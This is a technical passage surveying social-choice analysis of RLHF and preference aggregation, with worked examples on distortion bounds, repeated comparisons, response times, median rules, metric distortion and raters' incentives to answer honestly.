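An example adapted from Gölz and colleagues has β = 10 and three responses, a, b and c. For 99.9% of people, the utility is 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. For the other 0.1%, it is 1 for b and 0 for a and c. The reference model produces a and b about equally often and almost never produces c. The penalty keeps c rare, so training can only shift the balance between a and b. The average utility is 0.1 for a and 0.001 for b, so a is the better choice by a factor of 100.

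But suppose that c turns up in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as a or b, perhaps because the data came from a different model. Then nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c, and both nearly always lose. Response a wins about 0.06% of the time and b about 0.10%, because a few raters strongly favour b. The reward is therefore higher for b than for a, and RLHF shifts the model towards b. In direct comparisons, a would beat b 73% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

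With constructions like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer draws responses in linked pairs rather than independently, the distortion may have no bound for a given β. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee because both players in the game face the same limit on how far they can move.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, and isn't a basic property of RLHF. For a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, they find that the distortion is of order β × B, apart from logarithmic factors, in what they call a representative regime. Here B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and in the reference model, so a thousandfold mismatch gives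 a B of only about 7. If the comparisons come from the reference model itself, the distortion is O(β), the best possible order. They conclude in their plain-language summary that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues built their exponential example on a mismatch and left open what happens without one, a question the other paper answers. A developer can remove the worst case by collecting comparisons between responses from the model about to be trained, though this costs more than reusing an old dataset.

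All of these figures are for the worst possible population. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion on real data, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They gave the learning methods one simulated comparison per person. The comparisons followed the ratings without noise, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in its worst group, compared with 1.12 for serving all four coffees equally often.

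These losses are small, but the test could hardly have produced large ones, because Brodkey and colleagues required every method, and the benchmark, to stay fairly close to an equal mix of the coffees. They also didn't test RLHF with a fitted reward. Learning one mix for everybody raised average utility but lowered it for several of the groups. Their own method gives people different mixes depending on the groups they belong to, and it reduced the worst group's distortion to 1.08. In theory, it matches the guarantee of Nash learning for every group at once, and a group whose members share a favourite response can get a distortion close to 1.

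### Asking the same person again

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue that a single model that everyone shares still does best by following the average reward across types of user, and that this requires more information about the annotators. One source is a second answer from the same person.

Responses A and B from the earlier example each win half of the comparisons. If the developer shows each person the same pair twice, and their answers are independent, 31% pick A both times and 31% pick B both times, so the second answer doesn't help distinguish A from B. A third answer does help, because 24% of people pick A three times and only 19% pick B three times. Most of those who pick A three times are people who feel strongly about it.

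Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, turn such runs into an estimate. If p is the chance that a person picks A, then β times their difference in utility is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The chance that a person picks A the first k times in a row is p^k, so the developer can score each person by how many times they give the same answer before switching. Three As in a row score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 in favour of A, and three Bs score the same amount against it. If runs have no length limit, the average score divided by β gives the average difference in utility exactly.

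If each person gives at most m answers, the error shrinks exponentially as m grows. A limit proportional to log(1/Δ) is enough to rank responses whose average utilities differ by at least Δ, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method works with a limit of lower order. Most people don't need to reach the limit, because a version that stops at random, and gives later answers more weight to compensate, needs only a constant number of answers per person on average. In simulations with five language models and gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, the average was between 1 and 2.24.

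LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, had fewer than three votes per user in its January 2024 data, and those votes were on different prompts. Even if a developer can get someone to repeat a comparison, the choices probably won't be independent. Someone who remembers an earlier choice and sticks to it produces a long run of identical choices, which this method counts as a very strong preference. The developer also has to know β, and it has to be the same for everyone.

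### Two different comparisons, or one choice among three

A second comparison can be more useful if it covers something different from the first. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of numbers, as language models do internally, and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these numbers. Each person has their own weights, but everyone's weights form a vector of the same length. The developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, for example in caution alone or in caution and detail together.

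Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The developer asks each person about a random direction and adds up the directions that got a yes. Each person's expected contribution has the same length and points in the direction of their own weights, so the sum points in the direction of the average weights. This is consistent with the lower bound from Gölz and colleagues, because fixing the length of the weights rules out a population in which a few people care far more than the rest.

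A single comparison from each person can't reveal how divided people are. Suppose half of one population wants more caution and more detail, and the other half wants less of both. In a second population, half want more caution and less detail, and the other half want the reverse. Every possible comparison splits both populations evenly. Asking each person about both caution and detail would distinguish the populations, because only people in the first would answer both questions the same way. The difference matters to a developer who wants to avoid pleasing some users at the expense of others, because adding caution while cutting detail by the same amount would leave everyone in the first population indifferent but sharply divide the second.

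Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. A single comparison per person is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong, for almost any fixed definition of "strong". Using two comparisons requires the developer to record which answers came from the same person. RLHF datasets often omit this information, and the standard fit doesn't use it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both RLHF and Nash learning when each person gives many comparisons.

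Another way to get linked information is to show raters three responses at once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves that when each rater makes only a limited number of two-way comparisons, those comparisons can't identify the hidden preferences of different raters, even with infinitely many raters. Rankings of three or more responses can identify these preferences, even if the rankings are incomplete. The paper also adapts *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to raters with different preferences. It uses expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating each rater's hidden type and refitting the model for each type.

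People may not even need to rank all three. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under suitable structural conditions, asking only for the best of three identifies the distribution of utilities almost completely. MIT News explains that comparing three options can reveal correlations that two-way comparisons alone can't, such as a possible tendency for people who like independent films to like foreign films too.

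Offering a third option can reveal preferences that two-way comparisons miss. Suppose half of an audience likes independent and foreign films equally and prefers both to blockbusters, while the other half prefers blockbusters. Each kind of film then wins half of its two-way comparisons, as it would if everybody ranked the three at random. But when people choose among all three, blockbusters get 50% of the choices and the other two get 25% each, whereas random rankings would give each a third.

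### How long people take to decide

Response times can supply the missing information with only one comparison per person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological model of how people choose between two options. Evidence builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the option the person prefers, and the person decides when the walk reaches a boundary at b or −b. The drift speed equals the difference in utility between the options, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

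In the example of A and B, the minority who love A take 2.5 units of time on average to choose, and the majority who slightly prefer B take 6.1. Each response still wins half of the comparisons. But choices of A take 4.7 units on average and choices of B take 6.1, so the developer can tell that the people who prefer A care more.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting makes the average of these weighted choices equal the average difference in utility for any population. The weighting depends on a parameter b, which they estimate from how rare very fast answers are. As the number of people grows, the estimate approaches the true average and the distortion falls to 1.

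They also tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They hid who had made each choice and tried to recover the average of the 98 people's individually fitted preferences. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. A Bradley–Terry fit without response times levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is consistent with the theory, but the simpler method was already very close to the target.

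The method assumes everyone has the same boundary. If some people are just more careful, their slow answers will look like weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for this and for time not spent deciding, such as reading time. Reading could easily take up most of the time when both responses are long. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, although a developer could add a timer with little effort.

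## Where the geometry of preferences fails

Repeated answers and response times can show how strongly raters feel, but a poll for the median also depends on the shape of their preferences. The guarantee for a random sample's generalized median requires four conditions: the developer knows which scales matter, every rater has an ideal point on each scale, raters measure distance by ℓ1, and a rater's loss on one scale doesn't depend on the setting of another. When a condition fails, a larger sample usually just brings the developer closer to the wrong answer.

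### An ideal point on a known scale

Settings in the middle of the caution scale might produce half-answers full of hedges. Suppose that of every 100 people, 40 like a full answer best, 35 like a refusal best, and 25 like a half-answer best. The first two groups like the half-answer least, because it takes time to read and doesn't help. The median favourite is the half-answer, although 75 people would prefer either of the alternatives.

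A developer can check whether preferences are single-peaked by showing raters three responses at known levels of caution and asking which is worst. If they are, nobody picks the middle one, because raters whose ideal point is at or below it prefer it to the most cautious response, and raters whose ideal point is above it prefer it to the least cautious. People who answered at random would pick it a third of the time. If none of 299 random raters picks it, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the population would.

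A rater's ideal point can also depend on the topic. A rater might want a caution of 100 for questions about medicines and 10 for crime fiction. If the developer can set caution separately for each topic, each topic becomes its own scale, and adding scales doesn't worsen the expected ratio.

If a single setting has to cover every topic, the developer shouldn't ask for each rater's overall favourite. Suppose two raters want 0 on two topics and 100 on a third, and another rater wants 100 on all three. Their overall favourites are 0, 0 and 100, so the median is 0. But the total distance from the setting to what the raters want, over the nine combinations of rater and topic, is 500 at 0 and 400 at 100. The developer can fix this by asking each sampled rater about one topic drawn at random, because the poll then samples the combinations directly.

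Under ℓ1 distance, leaving a scale such as humour out of the poll doesn't distort the answers on the other scales. But the model's humour stays wherever training left it, and that may matter more to people than anything the poll settled.

### Straight-line distance

Suppose a model can add warnings, sources and examples to its answers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One rater wants only warnings, another only sources and another only examples. On each scale, two of the three raters want 0, so the generalized median has none of the features.

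| Outcome | Total ℓ1 distance | Total straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 3 | 3 |
| One rater's favourite | 4 | 2.83 |
| A third of each feature | 4 | 2.45 |

Under ℓ1 distance, leaving out all three features is best. Under straight-line (Euclidean) distance, all three raters prefer a third of each feature, which leaves each of them 0.82 from their ideal point instead of 1. Straight-line distance squares the differences before adding them, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. A single choice between no features and a third of each shows which measure describes a rater better. The rater who wants only warnings picks no features under ℓ1 distance and a third of each under straight-line distance.

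With only two scales and an odd number of raters, this unanimous objection can't arise, but the total distance can still be higher than necessary. Suppose that 50 people want only warnings, 50 want only explanations, and one person wants neither. On each scale 51 of the 101 want 0, so the median is 0 on both, as the one person wants. Everyone else is then a distance of 1 from their ideal point, for a total of 100. Half of each feature would reduce the total to about 71.4, so the median's total is about 1.40 times as large.

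This is nearly the worst case. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, proved that for an odd number of people n, the worst ratio in the plane is

√2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

In two dimensions, the coordinate-wise median's total distance to everyone's preferred points can be up to √5/2, or about 1.12, times the smallest possible total for three people. This worst-case ratio approaches √2 as the number of people grows. No other strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike and doesn't use chance has a lower one. A strategyproof rule can't simply choose the point with the smallest total straight-line distance, because people could sometimes move that point in their favour by lying.

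Sampling adds little to this loss. With two scales, ℓ1 distance is at least the straight-line distance and at most √2 times it. So if the expected total ℓ1 distance from the sample's median to everyone's preferences is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, the expected total straight-line distance is within a factor of (1 + ε)√2 of its own minimum.

With d scales, the same argument gives a factor of √d for the full median, or about 4.5 for 20 scales. For years this was the best known bound. Gravin and Jia (2025) showed in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d* that the worst-case factor is below 1.55 for any number of scales. If raters care only about the largest miss on any one scale, the factor is at most 3.

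### How the axes are drawn

The developer in the example with 101 people could have asked about the total amount of added material and the difference between warnings and explanations, instead of asking about each feature separately. On the total, 100 people want 1 and one wants 0, so the median is 1. On the difference, 50 want 1, 50 want −1 and one wants 0, so the median is 0. Together, these medians give half of each feature, which is almost exactly the best point.

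The choice of scales determines whether the model adds nothing or adds some of both, even when raters' preferences stay the same and they report them honestly. Under ℓ1 distance, the distance itself depends on the axes, so the developer has to find out which scales people actually use. Under straight-line distance, no set of axes is more correct than another, but the median still depends on which set is chosen.

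Every fixed choice of axes has some population that produces the worst case. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, draws the axes at random. The draw doesn't depend on the reports, so nobody can gain by lying, whichever axes come up. For any axes, the median's straight-line cost is at most its ℓ1 cost, which is at most the ℓ1 cost of the best point. A step of length 1 has an ℓ1 length between 1 and √2, depending on the axes, and the average is 4/π (about 1.27). The expected ratio in the plane is therefore at most 4/π, and Barak shows that some populations come arbitrarily close to it. With many scales, the worst-case ratio is between about 1.41 and 1.547.

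Comparisons between responses suit this method. Under straight-line distance, a rater prefers response b to response a exactly when their ideal point is on b's side of the perpendicular bisector between the two responses. A comparison is therefore a threshold question along the line from a to b, even if the responses differ on several scales. The developer can draw a direction at random and pick pairs of responses that differ in that direction.

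The advantage of random axes shrinks if the developer gives extra weight to large individual losses. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) measures social cost by raising each person's distance to the power p, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. The expected ratio rises from 4/π at p = 1 to 1.35 at p = 1.5 and √2 at p = 2, where random axes are no better than fixed ones in the worst case.

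### When scales interact

So far the loss has stayed below a small constant factor, but it can grow without limit if the value of one feature depends on the others. Suppose three raters each want two of three features: warnings and sources, warnings and examples, or sources and examples. Two of the three raters want each feature, so the generalized median includes all three. Each rater loses 1 if they get somebody else's pair, but loses 50 if they get all three features, because the answer is then too long to read. The total loss is 150, compared with 2 for any of the pairs. The 50 could be arbitrarily large, so the ratio has no bound.

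Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the rater who wants warnings and sources falsely says no to warnings, the model gives sources and examples, and that rater loses 1 instead of 50. A developer who suspects that settings interact this way can ask people to compare whole responses instead of individual settings.

Raters who differ only in how much weight they give each scale are less of a problem. A rater who cares ten times as much about caution as about detail still gets the best result by reporting honestly on both.

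### When the compromise is missing from the sample

Some options don't lie on a scale. Suppose a developer must choose one writing style for a model. A plain style is one step away from every other style, and any two of the others are two steps apart, so the styles form a star with the plain one at the centre. Anagnostides and colleagues use this network to show where sampling fails. With n styles and one person who favours each, the plain style has a social cost of n − 1 and every other style has a social cost of 2n − 3.

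If the developer samples half of the population and can choose only among the styles those people name, there is a 50% chance that the plain style isn't on the list. Every style on the list then has almost twice the minimum cost. Adopting one random person's favourite also keeps the expected cost within twice the minimum, so asking half of the population gains very little.

The compromise can also be missing on ordinary scales. If ideal points lie evenly around a circle, the centre is one radius from everybody, but each reported point is on average about 1.27 radii from people's ideal points. Barak proves that in the plane, no rule that chooses only among reported points can guarantee a ratio below 4/π, even if it is randomized.

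Three raters are enough to find the plain style if the developer knows the network. If they favour three different outer styles, the plain style is 3 steps from their favourites in total, while each favourite is 4 steps from the other two. The same reasoning works on any network without loops. Every link divides the options into two groups, as a threshold divides the caution scale, and the distance between two options is the number of links between them. The median of an odd-sized sample lies on the majority's side of every link, so the guarantee for the line carries over, and about 17 raters keep the expected excess to 10%. Loops cause more serious problems. Gravin and Jia report that on a ring, any strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can choose any option must be a dictatorship.

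A developer who doesn't know the network can add candidate responses that no rater named, but this isn't enough if raters then state only their favourites. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives an example on a star network, where the centre is one option and each of n voters stands halfway between it and their own outer option, one step from the centre. Every voter narrowly ranks their outer option first and the centre second. The centre is half a step from every voter, while each outer option is on average nearly one and a half steps from the voters. Any rule that picks only from first choices, even at random, therefore gives an average distance at least 3 − 2/n times the minimum.

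Comparing options in pairs can identify a compromise that raters' first choices don't reveal. With 100 voters, 99 prefer the centre to any given outer option, so the centre wins 99% of its comparisons and gets the highest reward in RLHF. In the example with warnings, sources and examples, an option with a third of each feature beats one with no features by three votes to none, and beats each rater's favourite by two votes to one. Adding candidates therefore solves the problem if the language model produces the compromise and raters compare it with the other options.

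Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda score, which favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Critics object that the score can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### Rules that need only rankings

A developer that can't place responses on a scale or a network can still ask people to rank them. *Metric distortion* measures how well a rule can do with rankings alone. Raters and responses are assumed to have positions that the developer doesn't know, and each rater ranks the responses from nearest to furthest. A rule's metric distortion is the highest possible ratio of the social cost of its choice to the minimum social cost, over all positions that fit the rankings.

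Suppose half of the raters prefer response A and half prefer response B, and the distance between the responses is 1. The raters who prefer B might be located at B, while those who prefer A are almost halfway from A to B. The average distance is then about 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, so choosing A gives about three times the minimum average distance. In the mirror image of this case, the raters are still evenly split, but choosing B gives three times the minimum. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a ratio below 3, while tossing a coin gives an expected ratio of 2.

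A simple rule, Plurality Veto, achieves 3 for any number of responses. Each response starts with a score equal to its number of first-choice votes. The voters then take turns to remove a point from the response they like least among those that still have points. The last response to run out wins. Each voter v has thus removed a first-choice vote that some voter u cast, for a response that v likes no better than the winner. If o is the best response, the triangle inequality gives

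distance from v to the winner ≤ distance from v to u's favourite ≤ distance from v to o + 2 × distance from u to o.

The factor of 2 arises because u's favourite is no further from u than o is, so the distance from o to u's favourite is at most twice the distance from o to u. Summing over all voters gives a bound of three times the minimum.

Random dictatorship achieves nearly the same ratio, 3 − 2/n, by asking one person. (The earlier figure of 2 − 2/n assumes that everyone's ideal point is on offer, which may not be true here.) But its results vary a great deal. Suppose that 9,999 people share one ideal point, the last person's is far away, and both are on offer. Random dictatorship picks the outlier's favourite with probability 1/10,000, and the total distance from people's ideal points is then 9,999 times the minimum. The expected ratio is about 2, but the expected square of the ratio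 is about 10,000.

The rule in *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by drawing three people. Two of them name their favourites, and the third chooses between the two. In the example, the outlier's favourite wins only if two of the three draws land on the same outlier, and the expected squared ratio falls to about 4. Fain and colleagues prove that the expected squared ratio is at most 21 for any population, so the expected ratio is at most 4.58. No rule that uses only people's top few choices can keep the squared ratio bounded as the number of options grows. In the plane, if everyone's ideal point is among the options, the expected ratio of their rule is below 1.97, while rules that use only top choices can't get below 2 in large populations.

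With 128 options, the three answers total 15 bits, whatever the size of the population. Knowing the geometry helps a great deal. When the options lie on a known line, the median of 57 raters, whose answers total 399 bits, keeps the expected excess within 5%.

RLHF does poorly by this measure if everyone chooses consistently. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) reports, citing earlier work, that the Borda score has a metric distortion of 2q − 1 with q candidate responses. No rule that uses only the population's split on each pair can have a distortion below 3, even if it is randomized.

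Asking raters for a little more information helps. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that uses only how often each response is the favourite among three. The rule picks a response at random from a lottery designed so that, if two responses are drawn from it and an opponent adds another, a random rater likes the opponent's response best at most a third of the time. Its metric distortion is 7/3, the lowest possible for any rule using the same information.

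| Rule | What it uses | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | One favourite | 3 |
| Random Referee | Two favourites and one comparison | At most 4.58 |
| Borda score | The split on every pair | 2q − 1 |
| Copeland rule | The majority on every pair | 5 |
| Plurality Veto | Every voter's ranking | 3 |
| Lottery based on triples | The split on every three responses | 7/3 |
| Best rule known | Every voter's ranking | 2.1248 |

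The last row comes from a more general lottery by Cai and colleagues, who credit the main ideas of the analysis to the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Earlier work had proved that no rule can get below 2.1126, which leaves little room for improvement.

A language model can carry out a lottery by varying its responses, but a lottery over many candidates may include some that most people find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin prove that a lottery over two well-chosen candidates is always enough to bring the ratio below 3. In general the improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but if half of the voters share a favourite, the ratio falls to 7/3.

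### Many candidates and noisy choices

These comparisons change when people make mistakes. Goyal and Sarmasarkar assume that the chance that someone ranks one response above another depends on the ratio of the two responses' distances from that person. In one version, the chance that a person ranks a response first is inversely proportional to the square of its distance.

Suppose everyone is at distance 0.1 from the best response and 0.9 from each of 100 others. In a direct comparison, a person picks the best response over any other 98.8% of the time. But the small chances of picking each of the others add up, so the best response is a person's first choice only 45% of the time. The response chosen by random dictatorship is therefore, on average, 5.4 times as far from people as the best response.

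In this version of the model, the metric distortion of random dictatorship grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of candidates. Plurality Veto also gets worse, because it too relies on first choices. The Copeland rule's distortion stays at or below 2 in large elections, and the Borda score's distortion stays below a constant. If people choose more consistently than this, the Borda score's distortion grows with the number of candidates again, though more slowly than 2q − 1.

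This matters more for RLHF than for an election with five parties, because a language model can generate hundreds of candidates for one prompt. A developer with many candidates and error-prone raters should trust comparisons more than favourites. The exact figures depend on the model of error. In the model used here, a rater 1 step from A and 2 steps from B is as reliable as a rater 10 steps from A and 20 steps from B. In the Bradley–Terry model with distances as losses, the second rater would be much more reliable.

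### Objections on principle

Some preferences can't be represented as distances between users and responses. Suppose one response tells a joke about a religion and another politely declines to. If one user is happy with either and so sits at a distance of 0.1 from both, the triangle inequality puts the two responses at most 0.2 apart, so no other user's distances to them can differ by more than 0.2. A believer who finds the joke intolerable and the refusal fine would exceed this limit.

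The bounds above depend on this limit. Suppose 99 people mildly prefer the joke, each with a loss of 0.1 if the model tells it and 0.2 if it declines, while the believer loses 1,000 if the model tells it and nothing if it declines. The joke wins 99 of every 100 comparisons, but its total loss is about 51 times that of declining, and the ratio grows with the believer's loss. The caution scale doesn't record strength of preference either. Someone who regards anything below 127 as wrong and someone who mildly prefers 127 both report 127, and the median counts them equally.

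Cai and colleagues note that without the triangle inequality, distortion has no bound in general. If people's utilities are on a common scale, a bound exists but grows with the number of candidates. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that in this setting, random dictatorship can lose a factor close to the number of candidates when people choose almost without error, compared with at most 3 when preferences come from distances.

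### Checking raters' answers for a pattern

Halpern and colleagues point out that people from different backgrounds and cultures disagree about how a model should behave. The median may still be suitable, because people can disagree strongly and all have ideal points on the same line. To find out, a developer has to check whether the raters' answers are consistent with a single line.

A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. But mistakes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a rater has a clear ranking of three responses and gives the wrong answer to each comparison with probability e, independently. The answers form a cycle if only the comparison between the top and bottom responses is wrong, or if only the other two are. The chance of a cycle is

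e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If raters answer 10% of comparisons wrongly, 9% of such triples will form a cycle even when nobody's preferences are circular. Pure guessing would produce cycles in 25%. To tell whether cycles come from mistakes or from circular preferences, the developer can ask the same questions again. If the error rate is e, the chance that a rater contradicts their own earlier answer is 2e(1 − e), and the chance that mistakes produce a cycle is half that. If cycles are much more than half as common as contradictions, some raters' preferences may be circular. This test assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that raters don't remember their earlier answers.

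Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Black's theorem rules this out if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. A developer can look for such cycles without knowing who gave which label, as long as the data cover all three pairs for the same prompt. Mistakes alone don't create a clear cycle if everyone is equally prone to them, because they move each share towards 50% but not past it. Finding no cycle is weaker evidence for single-peaked preferences than finding one is against them, since preferences that aren't single-peaked often produce no cycle either.

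Full rankings contain more information about the number of scales. Ten responses on a line have 45 midpoints between pairs, and a rater's ranking changes only when their ideal point crosses one of them, so raters can give at most 46 different rankings. In the plane, under straight-line distance, they can give up to 916, and without any restriction there are 3,628,800. Raters make mistakes, so a few rankings that don't fit a line are weak evidence of a second scale. A more robust test is to hide some of each rater's comparisons, fit models with one, two or more dimensions to the rest, and see when extra dimensions stop improving predictions of the hidden comparisons.

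The type of model also matters. An ideal-point model places raters and responses in the same space and predicts that people prefer nearer responses. A low-rank reward model treats each rater's reward as a personal mix of a few shared rewards. If one of those shared rewards measures caution, each rater wants as much or as little of it as possible, and nobody has an ideal point in the middle. Such a model might predict comparisons well without justifying a poll for a middle setting. One way to check directly for ideal points in the middle is to test whether many raters prefer a response at 64 to the responses at both 0 and 127.

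Even an ideal-point model that predicts well does not determine which axes to use. Rotating the space leaves straight-line distances unchanged, so every rotated set of axes fits the comparisons equally well. For the 101 people who disagreed about warnings and explanations, the developer could not tell from the data whether to take medians of the two features or of their total and difference.

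## Whether raters have reason to answer honestly

Tests of whether raters' preferences fit on a line depend on accurate answers, and raters can mislead a developer for two reasons. Some care how the model behaves and misreport their preferences to steer it. Others work for pay, don't mind how the model turns out, and answer with little effort or say what they think the employer wants to hear.

A strategyproof rule removes the first motive but not the second. A rater who doesn't care about the caution setting has no more reason to answer honestly when the developer takes the median than when it takes the mean.

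### How one rater can steer a fitted reward

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to steer the model. Each of c raters labels m pairs of responses. Each response has d known features, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that differ from person to person. A dishonest rater labels the pairs as if they had different weights.

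Suppose Ann cares only about warnings and Bob only about sources. Response A contains half a unit of each, and response B contains three quarters of a unit of warnings and no sources. A method called Pessimistic Social Welfare fits a separate reward for each rater and maximizes a cautious estimate of the total. With plenty of labels, it works from these numbers:

| | Ann's fitted reward | Bob's fitted reward | Total |
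|---|---|---|---|
| A, both honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, both honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A, Ann pretends to dislike sources | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, Ann pretends to dislike sources | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

By lying, Ann switches the model from A to B and raises her own reward from 0.5 to 0.75. If Bob cares equally about both features, the same lie also works under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the unhappiest rater.

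The pooled reward of ordinary RLHF can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with responses at 0, 2 and 3, the 55 people who wanted 0 could get it by claiming to prefer 3 to 2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this incentive to the Borda score and concludes that collecting labels is a mechanism design problem.

One liar can do far more harm than Ann does. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a single rater pretends to care intensely about a feature nobody cares about. The response that rater wants has a lot of that feature, so it wins. The liar gains almost nothing, and everyone else's reward falls from nearly the maximum to zero. However, the example lets one person claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. This particular lie would fail if the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same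 length.

### Why the impossibility result spares the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that making a method strategyproof can greatly reduce the total reward it achieves. With c raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/c of the highest possible total reward, even with unlimited labels.

The proof gives each response its own feature, so that raters' weights can express any ranking of the responses. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only rules that then give raters no reason to lie are dictatorships and rules with at most two possible outcomes. Suppose there are c raters, and the dictator values response 1 at 1 and response 2 at 0.99, while everyone else values response 2 at 1 and response 1 at nearly 0. The dictator gets response 1, which has a total value of about 1, when response 2 would have given nearly c.

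Adopting the favourite of a randomly chosen rater can still give a much lower total value than another option would. Suppose each of c raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Adopting a random rater's favourite gives a total of about 1, while adopting the shared second choice gives 0.99c.

Neither this limit nor the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the median, because single-peaked preferences don't allow every ranking. The last example can't occur if raters judge options by their distance from an ideal point. If two raters' ideal points both lie within 0.01 of a shared second choice, they lie within 0.02 of each other, so neither rater can find the other's favourite nearly worthless.

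To get a positive result for RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues add the assumption that the average features the model can achieve fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with any number of dimensions. The model can then set each average feature anywhere between its limits, whatever the values of the others. The impossibility example breaks this condition, because a model that gives one response more often has to give the rest less often.

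Inside the box, each feature varies independently, and each rater wants either as much or as little of it as possible. The median of the raters' weights on a feature is positive when most of them want more of it. The rule is therefore a majority vote on each feature, and no rater gains by voting against their own preference.

Real models will often break the assumption that the achievable features fill a box, with each feature varying independently. For example, a 200-word answer that adds warnings has less room for sources. The assumption also excludes a rater who wants a caution level of 50, because a weighted sum over a box is always highest at a corner. The developer could allow ideal points in the middle by adding the square of the caution level as a second feature, but a level and its square can't vary independently, so the achievable features would no longer fill a box. The median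 of reported ideal points and the median of fitted weights therefore suit different preferences.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a different approach to show that raters can have reason to answer honestly. In its framework, a deployed model makes a series of choices between two responses, and raters' utilities are again weighted sums of known features. If the raters' votes settle each choice separately, and extra support for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it, the voting rule is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by voting dishonestly.

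They also show that pooled RLHF comes close to such a vote. If the training pairs resemble the choices the model will face, the fitted model affects people, on average, as if it picked a rater at random for each choice and did what that rater would do. Perfectly consistent raters then have no reason to lie.

The 55 people in the example could gain by lying because training pushed the model towards the single response with the highest reward. Their lie about the responses at 2 and 3 did not hurt them, because the model never had to choose between those two. In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model does have to choose between them, so the lie makes it more likely to give the response at 3, which the liars like least. Whether raters have a reason to lie therefore depends partly on how hard a developer pushes the model towards high rewards.

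When answers are noisy, raters have a different reason to answer dishonestly, because they can gain influence by exaggerating. A rater who slightly prefers a response might honestly pick it 62% of the time, 12 points more than a coin toss. Picking it every time raises that margin to 50 points and gives the rater about four times the influence.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly and the majority leans slightly the other way. They tested the method on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. It lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare, because that pattern of preferences didn't arise in the data.

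### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The developer first fits these weights for each rater separately and puts a margin of error around them. The developer then takes the median across raters on each feature for every set of weights within those margins, which gives a range of possible medians. Finally, the developer rates each possible policy, meaning each way for the model to respond, by its reward under the least favourable of those medians, and picks the policy with the highest rating.

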